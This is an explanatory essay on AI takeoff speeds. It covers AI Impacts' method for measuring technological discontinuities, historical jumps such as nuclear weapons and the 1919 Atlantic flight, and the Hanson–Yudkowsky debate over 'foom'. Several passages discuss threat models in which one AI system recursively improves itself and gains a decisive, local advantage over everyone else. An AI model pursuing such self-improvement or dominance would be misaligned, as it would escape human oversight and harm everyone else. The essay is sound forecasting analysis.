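# Gradual or sudden progress toward general AI, and what exchange between disciplines contributes

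## What gradual and sudden progress mean, and how a jump is measured

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasters disagree as much about how AI will reach that level as about when. Some expect a long series of small advances, each system a little better than the one before. Others expect a large jump, in which one research group finds a method that takes AI from well below human ability to well above it. Another question is whether ideas, methods and people from other disciplines speed up AI research, affect whether it progresses gradually or suddenly, or do neither.

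Whether progress is gradual or sudden affects how much warning people would get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on two of the main participants in the debate, says that gradual progress would leave time to test systems slightly below human ability and to bring in governments, while a sudden leap would come with little notice. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to forecast AI, links large jumps to the chance that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

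### Models, compute and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are built on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers. It has the model predict an example or attempt a task, scores the result, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is a separate step that takes far less computation.

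Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. Once systems solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, their scores flatten, however fast the systems keep improving.

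A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. In the simplest version only compute varies:

$$\text{error} = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the part of the error that more compute cannot remove, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to earlier models. With $b = 0.05$, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent. A formula like this predicts average error, but not which tasks a model with that error can do. Better methods also lower the error, and researchers often express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

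### What people mean by "sudden"

People who call progress "sudden" may mean a jump in the level of some measure. Such a jump is usually called a discontinuity, a single advance that puts the measure well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts pointed to a 2007 discontinuity in computer chess, equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier pace.

They may instead mean a change of rate, a lasting change in how fast a measure improves. If a score that has been rising by two points a year starts rising by six, the gain in any one year may not look dramatic, but after a decade the score will be 40 points above the old trend.

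Whether progress is continuous or sudden is a separate question from how fast it is. Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every month since records began. After one more year on that trend, it is 4,096 times as high, so progress is very fast but still continuous. Now suppose another measure has grown by 2 per cent a year for a century, when one invention raises it by 22 per cent in a day, after which the old growth rate resumes. The invention produces a sudden jump worth ten years of progress, but few people outside the field would notice.

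The claim that progress will take few years is separate from the claim that it will be sudden, but the field's vocabulary has confused the two. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or, on an economic definition, from small to very large economic effect. Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to this usage because a smooth path may well take fewer years than a jumpy one, since weaker AI systems are already helping with AI research along the way. Suppose that general AI requires 20 years of research at today's speed. If AI gives researchers no help until the end, general AI arrives in year 20. If AI tools instead speed up research each year by a tenth of today's speed, the same work takes under 13 years, without a jump.

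Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) distinguishes two more claims, both about general AI itself, which he calls sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath. Sudden emergence is a jump to general AI. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes it as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to extremely capable ones. An explosive aftermath is a sudden transformation that begins once general AI exists. "Hard takeoff" has been used for both, so two people who predict a hard takeoff may be predicting different things.

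General AI can arrive suddenly without rapid change afterwards, and rapid change can follow a gradual arrival. General AI could come by small steps and then set off a very rapid transformation. It could also come as a surprise, through one lucky insight, and then improve slowly because the next insights are hard to find.

The mechanism people most often propose for an explosive aftermath is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates rapidly. According to AI Impacts, this feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but it could feel like one to onlookers if the growth rate rose quickly enough. AI Impacts is sceptical that this will happen, because positive feedback is common and very rarely runs fast enough and far enough to dominate.

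Copying could also make the aftermath of general AI sudden. Training a system takes much more compute than running it, so a developer with enough machines to train a general AI could soon run a great many copies. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied widely. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but it replaces one that is only slightly worse. On this view, copying can amplify an earlier jump but can hardly create one. The reply holds only if general AI has a slightly worse predecessor, which believers in sudden emergence deny.

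General AI may have several defensible arrival dates, years apart, depending on how many skills count and how weak the weakest is allowed to be. Before a system can replace a person in a job, it has to reach an adequate level on every skill the job needs, and by then it will probably be well past human level on some of them. In the review's example, a car safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be far better than people at noticing bicycles.

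### The size of a discontinuity

The size of a jump can only be measured against what people had reason to expect. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a survey of past technologies, expresses that size as the number of years the progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the number of years that actually passed.

Let $y_0$ be the last value before the advance, $y_1$ the new value, and $t$ the years between them. If the measure has been rising in a straight line by $r$ units a year, the trend predicts $\hat{y} = y_0 + rt$, and the size of the discontinuity is the excess over that prediction divided by past yearly progress:

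$$D = \frac{y_1 - \hat{y}}{r}$$

AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, it would have reached 610. The extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at two units a year, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technologies improve by a constant percentage instead. For an exponential trend with yearly growth rate $g$ (in logarithms), the prediction is $\hat{y} = y_0 e^{gt}$ and the size is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the growth rate:

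$$D = \frac{\ln(y_1/\hat{y})}{g}$$

If a measure doubles every two years and last stood at 100, it should reach 200 two years later. If it reaches 1,600 instead, it is eight times the expected value. That is three extra doublings, or six years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one day has a discontinuity of zero.

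The size of a jump is simple to calculate, but it depends on which curve is fitted to past progress, and choosing that curve takes judgement. Suppose that the doubling measure had readings of 25, 50 and 100, two years apart, before it reached 1,600. A straight line through the three early points rises by 18.75 units a year and predicts 137.5 for the next reading, so the discontinuity is 78 years, where the exponential curve gave six. Three points are too few to rule out either curve. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential in ambiguous cases, which usually makes jumps smaller when the curve is rising. It also waits for two surprises in a row before it accepts that a new, faster trend has begun.

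Sparse data can also make a change of rate look like a jump. Suppose a measure that doubled every two years starts doubling every six months. Someone who takes a reading each month finds four months' worth of progress at the old rate in one month, an excess of three months. Someone whose next reading comes four years later finds 16 years' worth, an excess of 12 years, and reports a substantial discontinuity, although the underlying history is the same. For reasons like this, AI Impacts keeps a separate label, "robust", for cases that a researcher judged to depart clearly from an established trend.

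Some measures have no trend to depart from. The number of general AI systems will go from zero to one, which this method counts as an infinite jump, but that is uninformative because the same is true of every invention. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and argues that little is lost, because if the first member of a new class mattered much, it would also raise some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The review acknowledges that its search may not have examined such broad measures properly, so the argument suggests where to look for a jump but does not prove that none will be found there.

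### One machine, two answers

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of trend. For example, a translation bureau might buy the best available machine each year.

| Year | Pages per day | Running cost per day | Pages per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | $10 | 11 |
| 3 | 120 | $10 | 12 |
| 4 | 130 | $10 | 13 |
| 5 | 400 | $25 | 16 |

On pages per day, the trend predicted 140 for year 5. The new machine exceeded that by 260, and past progress was 10 a year, so it is a discontinuity of 26 years. On pages per dollar, the trend predicted 14. The machine exceeded that by 2, and past progress was 1 a year, so it is a discontinuity of only two years. Both figures are correct, but the first matters more to a customer with an urgent contract and the second to the bureau's accountant. The same gap between the best result and the best result for the money is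 common in AI, where a developer can often buy performance with more compute.

Scoring rules can produce a similar effect. A task of fifty steps may count as solved only if every step is right. If errors are independent and a model's reliability on each step rises from 90 to 95 to 99 per cent, the share of tasks it solves rises from about 0.5 to 8 to 61 per cent. Anyone who tracks only whole tasks will see what looks like a sudden jump in ability.

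Someone determined to find a jump can therefore find one almost anywhere. AI Impacts tried to exclude measures constructed to contain a jump. Its example is the rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street during the period when her household found the cheapest shop. The useful test is whether people cared about the measure and worked to improve it before the jump.

### Lumpiness

Lumpiness is the extent to which a field's total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones, whereas a discontinuity is a single event. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes from an interview with the economist, frames the question of lumpiness as whether progress comes in large chunks or in a slower, steadier stream.

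Suppose two fields each gain 100 units in a decade. One makes a hundred advances of one unit each, so its top three account for 3 per cent of the total. The other makes three advances of 30 units and ten of one unit, so its top three account for 90 per cent. The second field is much lumpier, but it need not contain large discontinuities. If big advances have long come about every three years, the next one will be roughly in line with the trend. Lumpiness does increase the reward for being first, because a team that makes a large advance is suddenly far ahead of its rivals.

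In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes this lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. Tasks are lumpy when splitting them among specialised systems would be much less efficient than having one system do a wide range of them. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other, since small improvements shared by many teams could still lead to a few very broad systems, and a single great insight could lead to thousands of narrow ones.

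### What crosses between disciplines

Borrowing is taking an idea, a tool or a dataset from another discipline without working with its members, as when a programmer uses a method from a statistics textbook. In collaboration across disciplines, people trained in different disciplines work on the same project. A programmer and a statistician who design a study together are collaborating, even if every technique they use is old. A borrower needs only access to the published result, but may misread it. Collaborators have to find each other, agree on a question and learn some of each other's language, but someone on the project knows where the method fails.

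Disciplines can exchange ideas, mathematics, tools, data, problems and people. The artificial neuron, for example, was loosely based on physiology, and in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network with equations like those for magnetic materials. AI researchers also use graphics processors that engineers developed for video games, and data that other disciplines spent decades collecting. A discipline can also supply a problem, along with its own agreed test of what counts as a solution. People who move between disciplines bring habits and know-how that no publication contains.

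Any of these could raise the rate of progress, and some could also make it more uneven. Suppose chip engineers in another industry double the speed of their chips every two years for a decade, and AI researchers then adopt the chips all at once. The speed at which AI researchers can train a model would jump 32-fold in a single step, even though the engineers' own measure of chip speed had risen steadily.

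## How often past technologies jumped

Before asking whether AI is special, AI Impacts tried to find out how often other technologies have jumped. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three colleagues expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the speed of Atlantic crossings to deaths from syphilis.

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It gathered them by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data and set aside many suggestions that lacked it. At each data point, they noted any jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous trend, which they took to be the average rate between two earlier readings.

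This procedure gave 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Many mean little. Book production, for instance, has one data point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the fitted curve. Only 14 jumps were both large (at least a century) and robust, and ten events accounted for all 14.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
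| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
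| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one of these large, robust jumps. In any given year, a trend had roughly a one in a thousand chance of such a jump. Because the jumps were so big, they still supplied about 14 per cent of total progress in an average trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

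A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had made a sudden jump. Penicillin produced no jump in US deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have come into broad use. Computer chess, particle accelerators and telecommunications bandwidth all improved fairly smoothly, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The *Great Eastern* did make a large jump, since it was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it failed commercially, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. The estimate that it was 400 years ahead of the trend also depends on the choice of curve. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and measured against a hyperbola fitted to them, the jump is only 11 or 13 years.

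### Why the figures are at most an upper bound

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its figure of 32 per cent does not apply to technologies in general. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. People trying to name likely cases might list 90 trends, of which 30 contain a jump and 60 only look abrupt. A third of the listed trends would then contain a jump, compared with 4 per cent of all trends.

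AI Impacts therefore offers its figure as a loose upper bound. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic, so the events are also less varied than they look.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives by weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to a little under twice that of TNT. Nuclear weapons then raised it to 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945 and five million times by 1960, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. At the earlier pace, reaching 4,500 times would have taken six or seven thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about seven thousand years, and still more than three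 thousand if the trend is linear or leaves out gunpowder.

Several causes came together. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered phenomenon, and the energy it releases per kilogram far exceeds that of any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a tiny bomb and scale it up. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy and doubts that the chain reaction had much to do with it. (Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear pile concerns something else, the speed at which one pile goes from inert to reactive.)

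The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This spending may have been a response to the physics, rather than the reason for the jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible, and that once people took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national income. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that foreseeing a large jump is itself a reason to spend heavily, since small yearly sums would have achieved nothing.

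Early nuclear weapons brought no jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost a little over $10,000 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, with more than a hundred weapons in stock, nuclear bombing had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

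Knowledge from another field helped cause the jump to nuclear weapons. Makers of explosives had worked with chemistry for a thousand years, and no refinement of their methods would have led to fission. Nuclear physicists discovered fission and gave the reason to believe a bomb was possible.

### The Atlantic flight of 1919

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, around four times that of the fastest liner. Liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years.

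Aircraft had improved by small steps too. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes at least about 1,600 miles. Aircraft gained speed as they slowly gained range, but the Atlantic record did not reflect this until they could make the crossing.

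A simplified version with invented numbers shows how two smooth trends can combine into a jump. Liners and aircraft both start at 25 knots. Liners gain a quarter of a knot a year, while aircraft gain five knots a year and double their range every two years.

| Year | Liner speed (knots) | Aircraft speed (knots) | Aircraft range (miles) | Fastest crossing (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 6 | 25 |
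| 4 | 26 | 45 | 25 | 26 |
| 8 | 27 | 65 | 100 | 27 |
| 12 | 28 | 85 | 400 | 28 |
| 16 | 29 | 105 | 1,600 | 105 |

The previous trend would put the record at 29 knots in year 16, but it is 105. At a quarter of a knot a year, the excess of 76 knots is a jump of 304 years, although no column describing the machines themselves contains a jump. The crossing of the two speed trends produces a jump only because the range requirement kept aircraft from setting the record until they were far faster. If aircraft had had enough range from the start, the record would have followed their speed from year 0, growing twenty times as fast as before but without a break.

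The requirement was even stricter for intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's rough calculation, it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than the fastest aircraft of the time. Anyone following the speed of rockets in the early 1950s could therefore have forecast the jump.

Whether the flight counts as a contribution from another field depends on which field it is assigned to. Aviation, a separate industry that the First World War had pushed forward, became able to compete with ships on the same route, but shipbuilders borrowed nothing from aircraft designers. A cash prize from the *Daily Mail* also drew several crews into attempting the flight.

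### The ceramic superconductor of 1987

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, when they discovered that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. Over the next 75 years they raised the record temperature slowly, mostly with metals and alloys, and they thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

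In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had turned from alloys to oxides three years earlier, reported a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, this was a jump of 26 years relative to the earlier trend, but Grace does not count it as robust because that trend was uneven. The surprise was mainly theoretical. The next year a related ceramic, an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper, reached 93 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the extra 58 kelvin equaled about 141 years of progress. Subtracting the year that had passed gives the 140 in the table.

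The smaller step was therefore the important one. Once researchers knew that a class of unpromising materials could superconduct, they searched it and soon found much better superconductors. This discovery is weaker evidence for the value of other disciplines than the bomb is. Oxide ceramics were new to most people in the field, but Bednorz and Müller were already looking for superconductors when they tried them, and Grace describes a change of material but mentions no method or collaborator from another field.

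### Jumps and changes of rate

After 1987 the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. Grace noticed the same pattern elsewhere. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity. If the link is real, more fast progress may follow a jump.

She made the count at a glance and cautions against relying on it. The method may also account for part of the link, because sparse measurements make a change of rate look like a jump. This may be true of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press was invented. The faster rate also doesn't always last. Five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

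### Sempere's survey

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that its editors had not compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps (24 per cent of the technologies) seemed big to him, including aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and the transistor. He guessed that a third of those twelve, or 8 per cent of all the technologies, would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps.

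AI Impacts measured its jumps but chose trends that seemed likely to contain them, while Sempere's sample was fairer but mostly lacked measurements. The two surveys agree tolerably well where they overlap. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three.

A member of the AI Impacts team objected that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so at least one of them has probably jumped even if jumps are rare. Sempere then sorted his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each, but with so few cases he could easily have missed a real difference.

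Other critics disputed individual entries. A sudden rise in the use of petroleum, for example, may only show that people switched to a better product. Such switches are common and need not involve a jump in how well people can heat a house or travel. One critic accepted a 24 per cent chance of a jump at some time in a field's history, but put the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level at 5 per cent or less, because that is a single point on a long curve and many people are already working to advance AI.

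A broader objection to both surveys is that, with enough archives and hindsight, a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost any event, even if people outside the field had no time to react. European ships grew gradually, but they appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed anything away, and that he had counted wartime radar as a jump even though engineers improved it through several versions. The objection does limit what either survey can show about how much warning people get, because only those watching a trend can see the change coming.

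### Whether general AI would be an exception

AI Impacts has also reviewed eleven arguments that general AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, and found none convincing. It leaves the question open, and for most of the arguments it names evidence that would change its assessment.

People achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, although the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms, so some argue that a small improvement in a mind might have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and that much of human success may come from language and shared inventions. It would take the argument more seriously if researchers showed that individual humans far surpass apes in abilities that evolution was selecting for, or that individual ability explains most of human success. Some also argue that larger brains bring outsized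 gains, and that more computing hardware would too. If so, developers would presumably be using very large amounts of hardware long before they reached general AI.

Intelligence might also rest on one simple algorithm that somebody will find in a single step. AI Impacts is not persuaded by this argument for a jump, because people have invented many simple things before and jumps remained rare. To change its mind, it would need strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. To be persuaded by the argument from an intelligence explosion, it would need a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop, or quantitative models that predict one.

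Competition with human workers might also create a threshold, since a machine slightly worse than a worker could be worth little and a slightly better one a great deal. But AI Impacts points out that workers differ widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if it saw evidence that human abilities fall within a very narrow range on some dimension that is important everywhere, or that recent AI had jumped substantially on a measure people had already been trying to improve. It had heard that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned several board games with one method, was such a jump, but had not investigated the claim.

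All these replies assume that jumps are rare. AI Impacts wrote them when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and it called the base rate "extremely low". The finished survey contains fifteen events with robust jumps of at least that size. This weakens the assumption, though it is hard to say by how much because the sample was selected.

AI Impacts' second reason for doubt does not depend on the count. If reaching a certain level of performance promises a large reward, developers will spend more to reach it, until the cost uses up much of the gain. A gun that fired slightly faster might be a hundred times as useful, but makers would then be willing to pay nearly a hundred times as much to build it. Speed could therefore jump while value for money rose smoothly. Similarly, the first nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per weight but apparently not in energy per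 dollar. The survey provides little evidence for or against this argument. Only three of its measures were meant to capture value after costs. None showed a jump, but Grace notes that they were particularly hard to measure.

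## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether AI advances spread between teams

Even a very large jump need not leave one group far ahead, because rivals may be able to copy the advance within months. If they cannot, the group that found it may keep its lead. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about which outcome to expect from AI. They debated again in 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

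### The two forecasts

Yudkowsky expected a fast and local rise in the ability of a single AI system, which both men called "foom". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, though he thought his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. "Local" meant that one system would leave everything else behind, including every other AI project. Most of his critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that the rise would be local. He agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that the economy might then grow much faster. But he expected many AI systems and their owners to trade and copy one another's improvements, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

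Yudkowsky's forecast rested on insight and recursion. An insight, in his sense, is knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Recursion is the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, here within a single AI system that redesigns its own methods of thinking. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,156 generations, and the generations are extremely short. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, and thought it unlikely to improve at a pace people could follow.

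Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe such a story about an ordinary company. He imagined a firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and plans to emerge once it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

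Hanson doubted that a preview of modern software would have changed the outcome. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. In his view, Engelbart differed from the first human brains in how quickly and strongly a competitor's output helped it improve itself further.

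### Why copying limits a lead

Hanson listed some fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the others. Several involve sharing, which narrows the gap. Firms that learn about their rivals' work can copy the best of it, and common standards make what they learn easier to use. When firms buy parts from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. Other factors widen the gap, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early victories that make later ones easier.

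In the argument about sharing, a team's lead depends on whether its rivals can copy its improvements. If they can, the lead is roughly what the team can discover in the time they need to catch up. A team that improves its system by 2 per cent a month, with rivals six months behind, keeps a lead of about 13 per cent. If the rivals cannot copy anything, they have to rediscover every improvement themselves, and if a better system also makes its owners better at research, the leader pulls further away each month.

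An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two teams use their own AI systems for research, so each system improves faster as its ability grows, by 10 per cent a month at an ability of 100 and by 20 per cent at 200. The leader starts at 120 and the follower at 100. In the last column, the follower also closes half of the remaining gap each month by copying.

| Month | Leader | Follower, no copying | Follower, with copying |
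|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 249 | 180 | 247 |
| 10 | 1,726 | 613 | 1,724 |

The leader's advantage grows from 20 per cent to about 180 per cent in ten months if the teams can't copy each other, and almost disappears if they can. The leader progresses at the same rate in both cases, so copying doesn't slow the explosion here and only determines whether one team or both take part.

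Sharing can also make progress look smoother. When thousands of people publish small improvements and every team adopts them, each new system is only slightly better than the last. If one team makes a hundred improvements in private before releasing its system, everyone else sees their combined effect at once.

Hanson interpreted history by how easily advances spread. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Farming and industry also produced winners, but with a much smaller advantage over others, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Because world economic growth had sped up in three sudden steps, he expected another sudden change in the growth rate. He thought it would be worldwide unless the new barriers to sharing resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees.

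### Whether AI systems can exchange what they learn

Yudkowsky thought the barriers to sharing knowledge between AI systems would be high. Programmers in 2008 could download stored chess games or published code, but they could not buy finished knowledge and plug it into a new system, so each program had to learn for itself. He argued that even two copies of the same program would form their own internal concepts after seeing the same apple, and would in effect think in different languages. Sharing knowledge would be harder still between systems with different designs.

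He applied the same reasoning to improvements in a system's code, since a change that works in one design may be useless in another. General insights might be easier to sell, but a buyer would need to understand AI theory well enough to use them. An AI that understood this much could already improve itself, so he thought the explosion would start before trade between systems became easy. In 2011 he compared AI projects to species, which share genes among their own members but not with one another.

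This argument has a gap, because human programmers can carry an idea from one system to another long before the systems can exchange ideas themselves. Hanson replied that new technologies first appear in a confusing variety and then converge on a few designs. Steam cars and pneumatic mail are among the designs that lost. Visionary researchers may prefer to start from scratch, but makers of commercial software try much harder to follow standards and reuse code. He expected groups that shared and accumulated improvements to beat loners who did not.

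### Architecture and content

In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky traced much of their disagreement to whether a mind's power comes mostly from its architecture, the overall design by which it learns and reasons, or from its content, the enormous stock of facts, habits and strategies it has acquired. If architecture matters most, a small team with the right design could switch on a nearly empty system and let it learn the rest, a scenario the two men called "a brain in a box in a basement". If content matters most, the system has to get it from the rest of the world, and a team that works in secret cuts itself off from what it needs.

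Yudkowsky took the gap between people and chimpanzees as evidence that architecture matters, since the two have almost the same brain areas. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he believed most of it was junk, so the design of the brain cannot be very long. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred.

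Hanson compared a mind to New York. A planner could easily design a better street layout and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies in what its inhabitants are already doing. He also argued that people owe most of their present power to shared culture, so the rest of humanity would still outcompete an isolated group of humans with a somewhat better brain design.

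Yudkowsky pointed out that computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second and neurons at about two hundred. A machine that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that everybody has fast computers, so a team in a basement would still need a design nobody else had to get ahead. Yudkowsky agreed that whether such a speed-up was possible was a separate question from whether one team would get it first.

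They had already disagreed about the work of Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program ever written. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky called nearly all of its knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

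### The 2023 comparison

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since. Its author asked whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised. The author judged Hanson slightly ahead, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
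|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Marginally more likely not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they learn? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements carry over between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
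| Does design matter more than human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will a few large insights be enough? | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |

Readers disputed several of these verdicts, especially the one on exchanging knowledge. The essay's case for Hanson was that AI had largely converged on neural networks, and even on one kind, the transformer. Programmers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, for instance by connecting an image model to a language model. They can sometimes average two models' parameters to get a useful mixture.

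One reader replied that averaging works only for models with the same starting point and early training, and that companies usually train a large new model from scratch. Another imagined two language models, each trained on a fact the other had never seen, and doubted that anyone could easily combine their knowledge. Defenders of the verdict pointed out that a developer can train one model on another's output. Hobbyists were already doing this in 2023, using text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of LLaMA, which Meta had released.

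Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly discussing different things. Learned parameters are hard to transfer between separately trained models, as Yudkowsky expected, but designs and training methods spread easily, and a rival can gain some of a model's abilities by training on its output. Any route that lets other teams catch up, even an expensive one, would keep one team from pulling far ahead. How open these routes stay depends partly on how much AI companies keep secret.

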